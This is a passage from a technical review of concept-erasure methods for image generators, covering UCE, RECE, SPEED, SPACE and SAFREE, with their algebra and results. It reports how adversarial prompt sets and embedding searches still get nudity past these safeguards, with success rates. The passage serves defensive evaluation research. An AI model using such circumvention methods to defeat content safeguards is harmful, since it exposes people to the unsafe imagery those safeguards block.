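Gandikota and colleagues repeated the ESD paper's object test with the same ten ImageNet classes, known as Imagenette. The unedited model's average accuracy was again 78.2%.

| Erased class | Accuracy on it, UCE | Accuracy on it, ESD-u | Accuracy on the other nine, UCE | Accuracy on the other nine, ESD-u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 0.0% | 0.4% | 77.0% | 49.4% |
| Parachute | 1.4% | 23.8% | 77.4% | 65.4% |
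| Church | 8.4% | 54.2% | 80.2% | 71.6% |
| Garbage truck | 14.8% | 10.4% | 78.7% | 51.5% |
| Average of all ten | 2.6% | 12.6% | 79.8% | 63.2% |

UCE removed more than ESD-u in every class except garbage trucks. The classes that were not erased scored 1.6 points higher on average after the edit, but the erasure is unlikely to have caused this gain. The UCE paper's figures for the unedited model match those in the ESD paper exactly, so they may come from an earlier set of images, and a small difference in how the two sets were made could explain the gain. Erasing all ten classes together left an accuracy of 4.0% and lowered the CLIP score on COCO captions only from 31.32 to 31.02.

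Gandikota and colleagues protected no concepts in this test, to see how much interference the edit causes by itself. UCE's solution is then the same as TIME's, yet TIME had clearly disturbed neighbouring concepts. The results are compatible because Orgad and colleagues looked at cats after editing dogs, whereas Gandikota and colleagues looked at Imagenette classes as different as golf balls and French horns. Embeddings that far apart should give a small $s(c')$. The Imagenette figures are good evidence that UCE spares unrelated objects, which ESD-u did not, but they do not show how erasing French horns affects similar objects such as trombones.

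### Artists

One of UCE's main claimed advantages was that it could erase many concepts at once. Gandikota and colleagues tested this on 1,000 artists, erasing some and protecting all the rest, then measured general image quality on 30,000 COCO captions. They also used LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, to compare each image from the edited model with the one the original model made from the same prompt and starting noise.

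| Artists erased | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (lower means less change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

Image quality held up to about 100 erased artists and had collapsed by 500. The table has no row between the two, but in a separate series of sample images, the styles of artists who were neither erased nor protected began to change in quality after 300 erasures. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep generating good images. Another explanation, based on the algebra, is that each erased artist can add one more direction in which the matrix changes, and 500 such directions would take up most of a 768-dimensional space, leaving little of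 it unchanged for ordinary captions. It is also hard to separate the effect of erasing more artists from that of protecting fewer, because each extra artist erased in the test meant one fewer protected, with none protected at 1,000.

Protection clearly matters, though. In another experiment, they erased ten artists, varied the number of protected ones, and examined the styles of 100 artists who were on neither list. Those styles stayed nearly unchanged only when at least 500 other artists were protected. That is a long list for ten erasures, but the formula takes about the same time with 500 protected names as with five.

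### Nudity

On the I2P prompts, UCE cut the number of images in which NudeNet found nudity by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. ESD-x, which also edits only cross-attention, had a result close to UCE's. UCE changed other images less than ESD-u did. On COCO captions, its LPIPS was 0.12, compared with 0.23 for ESD-u, and its CLIP score was almost unchanged from the original model's.

These percentages depend heavily on what is counted. Gong and colleagues counted exposed body parts instead of images and found 646 for the original model, 186 after UCE and 121 after ESD-u, reductions of 71% and 81%. ESD-u removes more nudity by either count, which is consistent with the layers each method changes. Many I2P prompts never mention nudity, so their embeddings need not align with that of "nudity", and UCE can affect them only through that alignment.

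Erasing the word "nudity" with UCE mainly removes what the model associates with that word, which in this case was naked women. When Gong and colleagues gave the original model the prompt "nudity", NudeNet detected 89 female body parts and one male. After UCE had erased the word, female detections on I2P fell by 82%, from 204 to 37, but male detections fell by only about half, from 56 to 27.

### What RECE and SPEED change

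Two later methods keep UCE's formula as their core and address its two weaknesses, incomplete erasure and damage to other concepts.

RECE, the method of Gong and colleagues, adds targets to the list. After a UCE edit, the word "nudity" no longer produces nudity, but some other vector might still make the edited matrices output what the original ones did for that word. RECE finds such a vector $\tilde c$ by minimising

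$$\sum_i \|\hat W_i\,\tilde c - W_i\,c\|^2 + \mu\,\|\tilde c\|^2$$

over all the key and value matrices $W_i$. This is again a least-squares problem with an exact solution. When Gong and colleagues fed the resulting vector into the UCE model in place of a text embedding, the model drew naked people again. RECE therefore erases $\tilde c$ with UCE's formula, looks for a new vector, and repeats, running three rounds for nudity and one for artistic styles. The $\mu$ term keeps $\tilde c$ short. A shorter vector forces a smaller change to the matrix, and without this term the quality of unrelated images dropped markedly.

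The whole procedure takes 3.4 seconds and reduced the count of exposed body parts from 186 with UCE to 66. It loses some fidelity, with the CLIP score on COCO captions falling from 31.26 to 30.95. White-box attacks, which search for prompts with full access to the edited model, still succeeded about 65% of the time, compared with 80% against UCE.

SPEED changes how the formula protects concepts. UCE trades erasure against preservation, so a protected concept usually still moves a little, as the neighbour did when it shifted by 0.14. Li and colleagues offer a proof that this shift can never be zero, but the formula for $s$ shows an exception when there is a single protected embedding and it is perpendicular to the target. The exception is unlikely to matter in practice because text embeddings have so much in common.

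SPEED removes the error by allowing only updates that give zero for every protected embedding. In linear algebra these make up the null space of the protected set. If $P_0$ is the matrix that projects onto it, SPEED replaces $\Delta$ with $\Delta P_0$ and drops the sum over protected concepts from the objective. For the two-dimensional example, with the penalty on the size of the update kept at 0.1, the shift becomes

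$$s(c') = \frac{c^{\top}P_0\,c'}{\lambda + c^{\top}P_0\,c}$$

This gives 0.78 at the target, 0 at the neighbour and 0.41 at the paraphrase. UCE's values were 0.81, 0.14 and 0.50, so protecting the neighbour completely leaves slightly more of the paraphrase intact. If both neighbours were protected, the null space would be empty and SPEED could not edit anything.

The same thing happens more slowly in a real model, where every additional protected concept takes away a dimension. Li and colleagues therefore shorten the list of protected concepts. They compute how far an erasure without any protected concepts would move each candidate, and keep only those that would move more than average. They add slightly altered copies of these concepts' embeddings so that nearby embeddings are protected too. They also keep the outputs for the empty prompt and for the marker that begins every prompt exactly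 unchanged, because these two inputs affect every image. When they erased Van Gogh, these steps together lowered the average FID between images from before and after the erasure, in four other artists' styles, from 50 to 29.

The benefit is largest for long lists of targets. Li and colleagues erased 10, 50 and 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used a face classifier to check whether 100 other celebrities were still recognisable. Before erasure, the classifier identified these other celebrities in 90% of images.

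| Celebrities erased | Others still recognised, UCE | RECE | SPEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 67% | 89% |
| 50 | 32% | 20% | 88% |
| 100 | 21% | 24% | 86% |

All three methods removed the targets almost completely, with at most 6% still recognised. UCE damaged the model after far fewer erasures here than in the 2023 test with artists. The model's CLIP score on COCO captions had halved by 50 erasures, so the limit of about 100 concepts depends on what one erases and what one protects.

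### Weaker erasure on a larger model

On Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger U-Net model, UCE instead erases too little. *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) used it to erase Van Gogh's style, but a CLIP-based classifier still recognised the style in 86% of images, down from 100% before erasure. With SPEED, the figure was 92%. Giving erasure more weight in UCE's objective made no difference.

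Novello and Tonello blame the number of key and value parameters, which grows from 19 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 340 million in SDXL. They think UCE spreads the edit over so many weights that each changes only slightly. This can't be the whole explanation, because $s(c)$ depends on the embeddings, not the matrix size, so the target's output should still move nearly all the way to the anchor's. SDXL also passes a summary of the whole prompt to the U-Net outside cross-attention, and UCE doesn't modify that route.

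SPACE adds a penalty on the absolute size of every weight to UCE's objective, which sets 80 to 90% of the weights in the matrices being edited to zero. The new objective can't be solved in one step, but an iterative solver finishes in under two minutes. SPACE reduced recognition of Van Gogh to 72%. It also reduced recognition of Picasso, whom it was supposed to preserve, from 100% to 58%.

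## Erasure without changing weights: SAFREE

Unlike ESD and UCE, SAFREE changes no parameters. It alters only the text embedding of each prompt during image generation, so whoever runs the model can add or drop a target between images. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024) designed it mainly against unsafe content, but it accepts any list of phrases, including an artist's name.

### From phrases to a subspace

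The user describes the target with $K$ phrases. For nudity, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, ran SAFREE with 17 of them, among them "Pornography", "Erotic Art" and "Seductive". The text encoder turns each phrase into one vector, and these vectors become the columns of a matrix $C$. Their weighted sums form a subspace of the embedding space with at most $K$ dimensions. The matrix

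$$P_C = C\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

projects any vector onto that subspace. What remains of a vector $e$ after subtracting its projection, $(I-P_C)\,e$, is the part that no combination of the phrases can produce. The length of that part is the distance from $e$ to the subspace.

### Finding the tokens to change

SAFREE then looks for the tokens that pull the prompt towards the subspace. It leaves out one token at a time, averages the embeddings of the others to get $\bar e_{\setminus i}$, and measures the distance

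$$d_i = \left\|(I-P_C)\,\bar e_{\setminus i}\right\|$$

If the rest of the prompt is further from the subspace without token $i$, that token was holding it close. SAFREE flags the token when

$$d_i > (1+\alpha)\cdot \text{mean of the other distances } d_j, \qquad \alpha = 0.01$$

So a token needs to stand out from the rest of its prompt by only 1%. Here $\alpha$ is a sensitivity setting, unrelated to the guidance scale.

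A simplified case shows how this test behaves. Suppose every ordinary token has a distance of 1 from the subspace, the word under test has a shorter one, and the parts outside the subspace all point the same way. The formula then gives these results:

| Prompt | Distance without the word | Threshold | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens, one at 0.6 | 1.000 | 0.909 | yes |
| 5 tokens, one at 0.9 | 1.000 | 0.985 | yes |
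| 21 tokens, one at 0.9 | 1.000 | 1.005 | no |
| 61 tokens, one at 0.6 | 1.000 | 1.003 | no |
| 5 tokens, all at 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.606 | no |

In a short prompt, SAFREE flags a word even if it is only slightly closer to the subspace than its neighbours. When the target is nudity, "woman" in "a woman reading a book" might be such a word. In a long prompt, one explicit word barely changes the average, so SAFREE can miss it. If all of a prompt's tokens are equally close to the target, none stands out and SAFREE flags nothing. Real prompts are less uniform than this, if only because the encoder adds start and end markers, but averaging does dilute each word's effect as prompts get longer.

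Yoon and colleagues defend using distance by comparing prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a test set meant to provoke nudity, with ordinary COCO captions. The Ring-A-Bell prompts lay closer to the nudity subspace, and their images scored higher on NudeNet. But telling sexual prompts from everyday captions is easy. The comparison also measures the distance of whole prompts, which the token test does not use because it compares tokens only with others in the same prompt.

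### Projecting them away

Simply blanking a flagged token would disrupt the sentence, so SAFREE replaces its embedding with

$$e_i^{\text{proj}} = P_I\,(I-P_C)\,e_i$$

The factor $(I-P_C)$ removes the component in the unwanted subspace. $P_I$ then projects the result back onto the span of the averages $\bar e_{\setminus i}$, which is also the span of the prompt's own tokens. This is meant to keep the new vector close to what the user wrote. Unflagged tokens keep their original embeddings.

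The second projection can bring back some of what the first removed. For example, if a single unwanted phrase lies along the horizontal axis and a flagged token is at $(0.8, 0.6)$, the first projection gives $(0, 0.6)$. If the whole prompt spans only the line through that token, the second projection moves this to about $(0.29, 0.22)$. The result is much shorter than the original vector but points in the same direction, so it still has an unwanted component. A real prompt spans many more dimensions, which makes it easier to avoid the unwanted subspace, but the formula doesn't guarantee a vector perpendicular to it.

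Yoon and colleagues compared projection with blanking on two sets of prompts meant to provoke nudity. With blanking, 43.0% of the P4D prompts and 51.2% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts still succeeded, compared with 41.7% and 59.7% with projection. Overall, projection suppressed nudity no better than blanking, but it did better on ordinary images, with an FID of 36.5 compared with 37.6 for blanking.

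### How many steps use the changed prompt

The changed embedding guides only part of the generation. SAFREE computes

$$t' = \gamma\cdot\text{sigmoid}\big(1-\cos(p,\,p_{\text{proj}})\big), \qquad \gamma = 10$$

where $p$ is the original prompt embedding and $p_{\text{proj}}$ is its projected version. It rounds $t'$ to a whole number of steps and uses the original prompt for all the others. Yoon and colleagues number the starting noise as zero, so the changed steps are presumably the first ones.

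If projection leaves the prompt's direction unchanged, the cosine is 1 and $t' = 10 \times \text{sigmoid}(0) = 5$ steps. If the original and projected embeddings are perpendicular, the cosine is 0 and $t' = 10 \times \text{sigmoid}(1) \approx 7.3$, or 7 steps. The maximum, for exactly opposite embeddings, is $10 \times \text{sigmoid}(2) \approx 8.8$, or 9 steps.

Under this rule, the number of filtered steps differs by only about two between the most and least affected prompts, and it can never be zero. That range is too narrow to filter strongly when a prompt is undesirable and hardly at all when it is safe, which is how Yoon and colleagues present the rule. SAFREE leaves a harmless prompt's embedding unchanged only if the token test flags nothing. In a run of 50 steps, at least 43 normally use the original prompt, including any unwanted words, so the method depends on the later steps not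 undoing the changes made in the early ones.

The step rule seems to work about as well as changing the prompt at every step. Adding it to projection raised the success rate of the P4D prompts from 41.7% to 46.1% but left the rate for the MMA-Diffusion prompts almost unchanged, at 59.8%. FID on ordinary captions improved only from 36.5 to 36.1. *InGuard* (2026) describes a similar later design in which the changed embeddings guide every step and a gradual weight replaces the yes-or-no flag.

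### Damping some frequencies

SAFREE's last stage works on the U-Net's internal features. At each step, it computes these features for both the original and the changed prompt. It then applies a Fourier transform to separate each set into low frequencies, which carry the overall layout, colour and style, and high frequencies, which carry finer patterns. SAFREE multiplies some of the changed prompt's low-frequency components by a factor below 1.

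The paper is unclear about which components this stage damps. The text describes them as weaker than their counterparts under the original prompt, but the equation damps the stronger ones. The equation fits the stated purpose better, since it reduces features that the changed prompt has amplified. Once generation returns to the original prompt, the two sets of features are identical and this stage has no effect. Adding it to the other stages lowered the success rate of the P4D prompts from 46.1% to 38.4%, but that of the MMA-Diffusion prompts only from 59.8% to 58.5%.

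### What sets SAFREE's reach

ESD and UCE change the weights for one phrase, which also affects synonyms and sub-types as a side effect. SAFREE lets the user list those terms directly. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) uses 12 phrases per target, including synonyms, sub-breeds and wordings such as "a photo of a dog", so SAFREE may suppress a particular breed in that set-up just because its name was on the list. Nobody can list every phrase for a broad concept, and *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes SAFREE's erasure of such concepts as covering only part of their range.

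Lengthening the list has a drawback, because each phrase that points in a new direction removes another dimension from the flagged tokens. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* tested the effect of covering several targets, using 60 prompts for each of seven kinds of harmful content. A vision-language model sorted the images into safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe and no longer relevant to the prompt. The unedited model produced safe or only partly unsafe images for 35.0% of the prompts. SAFREE raised this to 54.5% when it targeted one kind at a time, but only to 41.9% when it targeted all seven together. For shocking content, the share fell from 81.7% to 25.0%. The researchers attribute the drop largely to images that had lost their meaning.

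The text encoder also limits SAFREE's reach, since SAFREE can remove only what the encoder places near the listed phrases. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, argue that closeness in CLIP's space is a poor guide to what a word makes the model draw. They rank words by how similarly the words steer denoising, and report more complete erasure than with a method that searches CLIP's space for related concepts.

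Encoders also mix information between tokens, which makes a concept harder to remove. *CGCE* (2025) gives an example using T5, a language-model encoder found in newer image generators, and the prompt "A woman naked posing for a photo shoot". SAFREE changed the flagged tokens, but the embedding of "woman" still carried some of the meaning of "naked". Even projecting every token removed the concept only partly. *Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to token-by-token projection and instead subtracts a concept direction from the whole prompt embedding. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* adjusts the embedding according to a safety score for the predicted final image, rather than the embedding's closeness to a phrase.

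Because the token test is relative, SAFREE's reach varies with the prompt, even for one list and one encoder. It may change the word "woman" in a five-word prompt and leave it unchanged in a paragraph. With UCE, the shift in a given embedding depends only on that embedding, and an ESD model uses the same edited weights for every prompt. One can therefore map the reach of a weight edit once, concept by concept, while a map for SAFREE would hold only for the prompt templates used to make it.

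### The original results

Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with I2P and four sets of prompts meant to get nudity past a safeguard. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded, so lower is better. MACE, another comparison method, edits cross-attention directly and uses small trained add-ons.

| Method | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk |
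|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 17.8 | 98.7 | 83.1 | 95.7 | 69.7 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 75.0 | 52.8 | 87.3 | 76.1 |
| UCE | 10.3 | 66.7 | 33.1 | 86.7 | 43.0 |
| RECE | 6.4 | 38.1 | 13.4 | 67.5 | 65.5 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 11.5 | 74.2 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 47.9 |
| MACE | 2.3 | 14.6 | 7.6 | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| SAFREE | 3.4 | 38.4 | 11.4 | 58.5 | 28.2 |

SAFREE did better than ESD and UCE on every set and roughly matched or beat RECE. MACE suppressed more but did more damage to ordinary images, with a CLIP score of 29.4 on COCO captions, against 31.1 for SAFREE and 31.3 for the unedited model. Still, more than half of the MMA-Diffusion prompts got past SAFREE. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that it can also fail when a harmful prompt is much more implicit.

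In the style tests, GPT-4o chose the artist of each image from five names. When SAFREE targeted Van Gogh, GPT-4o picked him for 35% of the images prompted in his style, down from 95% and not far above the 20% expected from guessing. With UCE, the figure stayed at 95%. When SAFREE targeted Kelly McKernan, the corresponding figure fell from 80% to 40%.

The method also worked on other generators without retraining. On SDXL, it reduced the success rate of the P4D prompts from 70.9% to 28.5%, and that of the UnlearnDiffAtk prompts from 34.5% to 24.6%. On the video generator CogVideoX-5B, it reduced the share of videos that GPT-4o judged unsafe from 76% to 30% for sexual prompts, but only from 80% to 59% for violent prompts.

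SAFREE needs no preparation, but it makes every image take longer to generate. On the same graphics card, an image took 9.85 seconds with SAFREE and 6.78 with an ESD model. ESD needed about 4,500 seconds of training beforehand, so at these speeds it takes less total time than SAFREE after roughly 1,500 images. UCE's edit is so quick that UCE takes less total time than SAFREE from the first image.

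### Later comparisons with ESD

*ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) tested several methods on all 4,703 I2P prompts and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet at a cut-off of 0.6. The unedited model produced 810 detections, ESD 133 and SAFREE 85. Without feet, bellies and armpits, the counts are 435, 65 and 33, so SAFREE's lead over ESD doesn't depend on these milder categories.

Han and Li's comparison of SAFREE with ESD may depend on the version of ESD, which they don't specify. Xiong and colleagues used the same number of I2P prompts and the same cut-off, and found 82 detections for SAFREE, almost the same as Han and Li. But they tested both versions of ESD. SAFREE did much better than ESD-x, which had 410 detections, but worse than ESD-u, the version recommended for nudity, which had 55.

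On prompts meant to defeat safeguards, the ranking of SAFREE and ESD changes from paper to paper. The original SAFREE paper placed SAFREE ahead, but Han and Li found that ESD gave safe images for 83% of their P4D prompts and SAFREE for 73%. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, SAFREE is ahead again, with fully explicit images for 21% of the P4D prompts against 31% for ESD. The last two tests used different selections of P4D prompts (272 and 151) and different judges. The results support the claim that SAFREE is competitive with fine-tuning at suppressing nudity, but they don't establish which is better.

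### Adding SAFREE to an unlearned model

SAFREE works on the prompt and unlearning works on the weights, so combining them could easily add a second layer of protection. Shin and colleagues tried this with DUO, a method that fine-tunes a model on pairs of unsafe and safe images. They trained four versions of increasing strength and tested them with 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity and 150 I2P prompts for violence. The table shows the percentage of images that detectors classified as safe.

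| Strength of unlearning | Nudity, DUO alone | Nudity, with SAFREE | Violence, DUO alone | Violence, with SAFREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 44.2 | 56.8 | 18.7 | 57.3 |
| Second weakest | 71.6 | 68.4 | 61.3 | 79.3 |
| Second strongest | 92.6 | 84.2 | 75.3 | 78.7 |
| Strongest | 89.7 | 93.7 | 60.7 | 54.0 |

SAFREE helped the weakest DUO model in both tests, considerably so for violence, but sometimes made the other versions worse. The title's "ineffective" is therefore too strong if only safety is considered. Shin and colleagues also measured how similar each image stayed to the original model's, and those results weaken the case for combining the two methods. For violence, somewhat stronger unlearning was better on both safety and similarity than adding SAFREE. The weakest DUO model with SAFREE produced 57.3% safe images at a similarity of 0.75, while the next stronger DUO model alone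 produced 61.3% at 0.82.

Their explanation is that an unlearned model has already stopped responding to explicit phrases such as "Sexual Acts", so guidance built from those phrases has little effect. This fits Safe Latent Diffusion well, which relies on the model's own response to the phrase. But SAFREE takes its subspace from the text encoder, so the subspace stays the same if unlearning left the encoder unchanged. The problem is more likely that SAFREE removes directions the model already ignores, while the remaining nudity comes from other directions.

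Shin and colleagues tested a remedy that fits this explanation. For each unlearned model, they searched for an embedding that made it reproduce a set of harmful images, then gave SAFREE that single vector in place of the phrases. The share of safe images in the nudity test rose to 95–99% for all four versions. Similarity to the original images fell further, to 0.49–0.63, compared with 0.55–0.68 for DUO with ordinary SAFREE. The search takes about 15 minutes per model and needs a collection of harmful images, whereas ordinary SAFREE needs only a list of words.

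## How erasing one concept affects others: distance and locality

Erasing "cat" from a text-to-image model also changes the images it generates for "tiger", and sometimes for "bicycle". For ESD and UCE, the algebra predicts a larger change for prompts whose text embeddings align with the target's. However, other measures of how close two concepts are can give a different result from text embeddings for the same pair of prompts.

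### Four ways to measure distance

The measure of distance that takes the least compute is the similarity between text prompts, because it doesn't require generating images. CLIP's text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Saha and colleagues use it to measure how close each prompt in their benchmark is to the target. The similarity depends only on the encoder, so it stays the same after any erasure that doesn't change the encoder.

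Saha and colleagues also count attribute changes between prompts built from a fixed template of size, colour, material and object. Adding, removing or replacing one attribute is one step, so "small red car" is two steps from "car", and "blue car" is one step from "red car". All attributes count equally, although changing a car from metal to wood probably alters the picture more than changing its colour.

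Image-based measures compare concepts through generated pictures. One method uses a network such as DINOv2 to turn each picture into a feature vector, then compares the vectors by cosine similarity, as with text embeddings. Bui and colleagues instead generated 500 pictures of English springer spaniels and counted how often other classes appeared among the top ten predictions of a classifier, ResNet-50. "Clumber spaniel" appeared for 315 pictures and "Border collie" for 39, so by this measure the Clumber spaniel is closer to the English springer.

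The last measure uses the diffusion model itself. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, give the model the same noisy latent with two different prompts and compare its noise predictions:

$$d(p_a, p_b) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|\epsilon(z_k, t_k, p_a) - \epsilon(z_k, t_k, p_b)\right\|^2$$

Here $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the prompts, and the sum runs over $K$ pairs of a noisy latent $z_k$ and a denoising step $t_k$. A small value means the model treats the two prompts almost alike, so redirecting one to the other should take only a small edit.

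At the first update, ESD's loss equals $(1+\eta)^2$ times the noise-prediction distance between the target phrase and the empty prompt, except that ESD computes this distance using partly denoised images as latents.

The formula gives a mean squared difference, which is not strictly a distance. If three prompts led to predictions of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the squared differences would be 0.01 between the first two, 0.04 between the last two and 0.09 between the first and the last. The last figure is larger than the sum of the other two, which can't happen with a distance. George and colleagues use the formula only to rank candidates, so this doesn't matter for their purpose.

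Their choice of latents is more questionable. To save time, they add noise to Gaussian random numbers instead of to an image's latents. In the proportions they use, the result is still Gaussian noise, so the model never receives a partly formed image, even at steps where it normally would. George and colleagues reply that all candidates share the same latents, so any bias should cancel out of the ranking. They also report that latents derived from images led to the same selection in most cases.

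### Close by one measure, far by another

When Bui and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with "waste collection vehicle", the classifier's top guess was "garbage truck" for 97.5% of the images, although the two phrases share no words. The prompt "garbage truck" itself reached only 83.2%. "Welsh springer spaniel" differs from "English springer spaniel" by one word, but the classifier's top guess was "English springer" for just 2.5% of its images, because ImageNet has a separate class for the Welsh breed. "English springer" was among the top five guesses for 72.5% of them. Whether a prompt counts as a synonym or a neighbour can therefore depend on how the same images are scored.

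The same word can also describe very different images. George and colleagues compare an Apple logo on a laptop lid with a sliced apple on a cutting board. Another company's logo is a useful replacement for the Apple logo, and another red fruit is a useful replacement for the sliced apple.

Artistic concepts can also be linked by associations that a dictionary would not list. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) shows that after SPM, a method that adds small adapters to the network, had erased "Van Gogh style" from a model, the prompt "A painting of starry night" still produced a picture in that style. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that "naked" was close to "nudity" in noise-prediction distance, but "sexual" and "erotic" were much further away. After ESD had erased "nudity", the predictions for the distant words had hardly changed.

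No distance measure is best for every purpose. UCE edits matrices that take only text embeddings as input, so distance in text space should predict its direct effects fairly well. ESD-u changes layers that process image features, so image-based or noise-based distances are more plausible predictors of its effects. George and colleagues argue for using noise predictions in general, because these depend on the weights that erasure will change.

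They tested this by varying the measure their method used to choose replacements and protected neighbours. After one erasure, the model still drew 84% of related concepts correctly with noise-based selection, 81% with CLIP-based selection and 86% when a language model made the choices unaided. After ten successive erasures, the figures were 74% for noise-based selection, 61% for CLIP and 60% for the language model. The evidence for using noise-prediction distance is therefore good for repeated erasure but weak for a single erasure.

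### The 25-concept impact graph

Bui and colleagues measured side effects directly, without first choosing a distance. They selected 25 ImageNet classes in five groups, each with a lead concept and four related ones. They picked the related concepts by the same classifier count as for the springer spaniels. The table gives these counts, out of 500 images of each lead concept.

| Lead concept | Related concepts |
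|---|---|
| English springer | Clumber spaniel (315), English setter (160), Blenheim spaniel (45), Border collie (39) |
| Garbage truck | Moving van (244), fire engine (188), ambulance (97), school bus (33) |
| French horn | Bassoon (327), trombone (210), oboe (199), saxophone (38) |
| Church | Monastery (445), bell cote (274), dome (134), library (17) |
| Cassette player | Polaroid camera (78), loudspeaker (51), typewriter keyboard (19), projector (9) |

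The concepts in some groups are more closely related than those in others. The classifier listed "monastery" for most church images, but it listed even the closest relative of the cassette player for fewer than one in six cassette player images.

For each erasure, Bui and colleagues generated 500 images of each concept and computed its top-five detection rate. If $R(c)$ is this rate for concept $c$ in the original model and $R_e(c)$ the rate after erasing $e$, the impact is

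$$\Delta(e \to c) = R(c) - R_e(c)$$

If erasing one concept lowers another from 98% to 60%, the impact $\Delta$ is 38 points. Arrows from each erased concept to every other concept, weighted by $\Delta$, form a graph of which erasures harm which concepts.

Bui and colleagues do not name the erasure method behind the graph, in either the main text or the appendix. They give only a general objective, with the empty prompt as the anchor:

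$$\|\epsilon_\theta(e) - \epsilon^*(\varnothing)\|^2 + \|\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing) - \epsilon^*(\varnothing)\|^2$$

The first term is ESD's loss with $\eta = 0$, and the second keeps the prediction for the empty prompt from changing, which ESD's loss doesn't do. The graph is evidence about erasure towards an empty prompt, and ESD or UCE as published might give different numbers.

The main finding is that erasing a concept strongly affects only concepts close to it, a property called locality. Erasing "English springer" reduced its detection rate to zero and clearly lowered the rates of the other four dogs. The rates for nearly all the trucks, instruments, buildings and devices stayed about the same. Erasing "Taylor Swift", "Van Gogh", "gun" or "nudity" also had little effect on most of the 25 concepts, none of which is close to these targets. The pattern held with other anchors and on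 Stable Diffusion 2.1.

The effects are also asymmetric. Erasing concept A can harm concept B more than erasing B harms A.

Almost every erasure harmed the same two concepts, "bell cote" (a small structure that holds bells on a church roof) and "oboe". Even erasing "English springer" harmed both. Before any erasure, the classifier detected them in only about 60 to 80% of the images, compared with nearly 100% for most other concepts. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the sensitive pair was "bell cote" and "projector", which that model also drew poorly before erasure.

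### A radius, and two findings that do not fit it

Locality suggests that each erasure affects concepts within a sphere around its target. One can define the locality radius as the distance at which the effect falls below a chosen threshold. Suppose an erasure lowers scores for concepts at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 by an average of 60, 35, 12 and 4 points. With a threshold of 10 points, the radius lies between 3 and 4, and with a threshold of 30 it lies between 2 and 3.

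The term is shorthand. Papers on erasure describe locality or ripple effects but do not define a universal radius, and its value would depend on the method, model, distance measure and threshold. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* comes close to the idea by using a cut-off distance between average activations to separate a target's neighbours from unrelated controls such as "cactus" and "jellyfish". Bui and colleagues' graph shows effects concentrated within groups, but it has no distance axis from which to read a radius.

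Because the effects of erasure can be asymmetric, a single radius cannot fit every target when the distance measure is symmetric. If "oboe" lies within a given distance of "bassoon", then "bassoon" lies within the same distance of "oboe", so with equal radii, erasing either one would affect the other. Cosine similarity, attribute counts and noise predictions are all symmetric measures. The classifier count is not, because pictures of A can resemble B more often than pictures of B resemble A.

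Under UCE's formula, erasing one concept can shift a second more than erasing the second would shift the first, even though the distance between them is symmetric. With no protected concepts and embeddings of equal length, each shift is the same fraction $s$ of the gap between the erased concept's old output and the anchor's. That gap differs between concepts, so erasing the one with the larger gap shifts the other more.

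Giving each target its own radius would allow for this, but it would not explain why the detection rate for "oboe" fell. A sphere around "English springer" wide enough to contain "oboe" would presumably also contain many of the concepts that were unharmed. Chance doesn't explain the drop either. With 500 images per measurement, the difference between two detection rates varies randomly by about three points, and even the smallest drop for "oboe" under the stricter top-one count was more than 30 points.

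Bui and colleagues call these concepts abnormal and leave the cause open. Erasure may do slight damage almost everywhere but noticeably lower detection rates only for concepts that were already hard to recognise. Suppose each image has a recognisability score, the scores for a concept follow a bell curve, and the detector accepts any image above a fixed threshold. If an erasure lowers every score by half a standard deviation, a concept with a detection rate of 99.4% falls to 97.7%, while one at 60% falls to 40%. The damage is the same, but $\Delta$ is about twelve times as large for the weak concept. Even a shift large enough to lower the weak concept to 30% would lower the strong one by less than four points.

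Other results from the same experiment fit this account. When Bui and colleagues measured the classifier's confidence instead of its yes-or-no answers, they found weak effects on concepts far from the target too. They therefore emphasise that an erasure doesn't *strongly* affect distant concepts. If the account is right, a measured radius depends on the detector's tolerance as well as on the erasure, and general damage may show up first in a model's weakest concepts.

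### How steep is the fall-off?

The fall-off looks gentler when researchers measure changes in the images directly. In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) chose 8 near, 8 middle and 8 far concepts for each target and compared images generated before and after erasure. Their damage score combines changes in content, measured with CLIP and DINOv2 features, and changes in style. If distance made no difference, each set of eight would receive a third of the total damage.

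For objects, the near concepts received 39% and the far ones 29%. For artists' styles, the shares were almost even, at 35% and 33%, and a second measure of style gave similar results. Near concepts also made up 47% of the eight most damaged concepts for objects, but 37% for styles.

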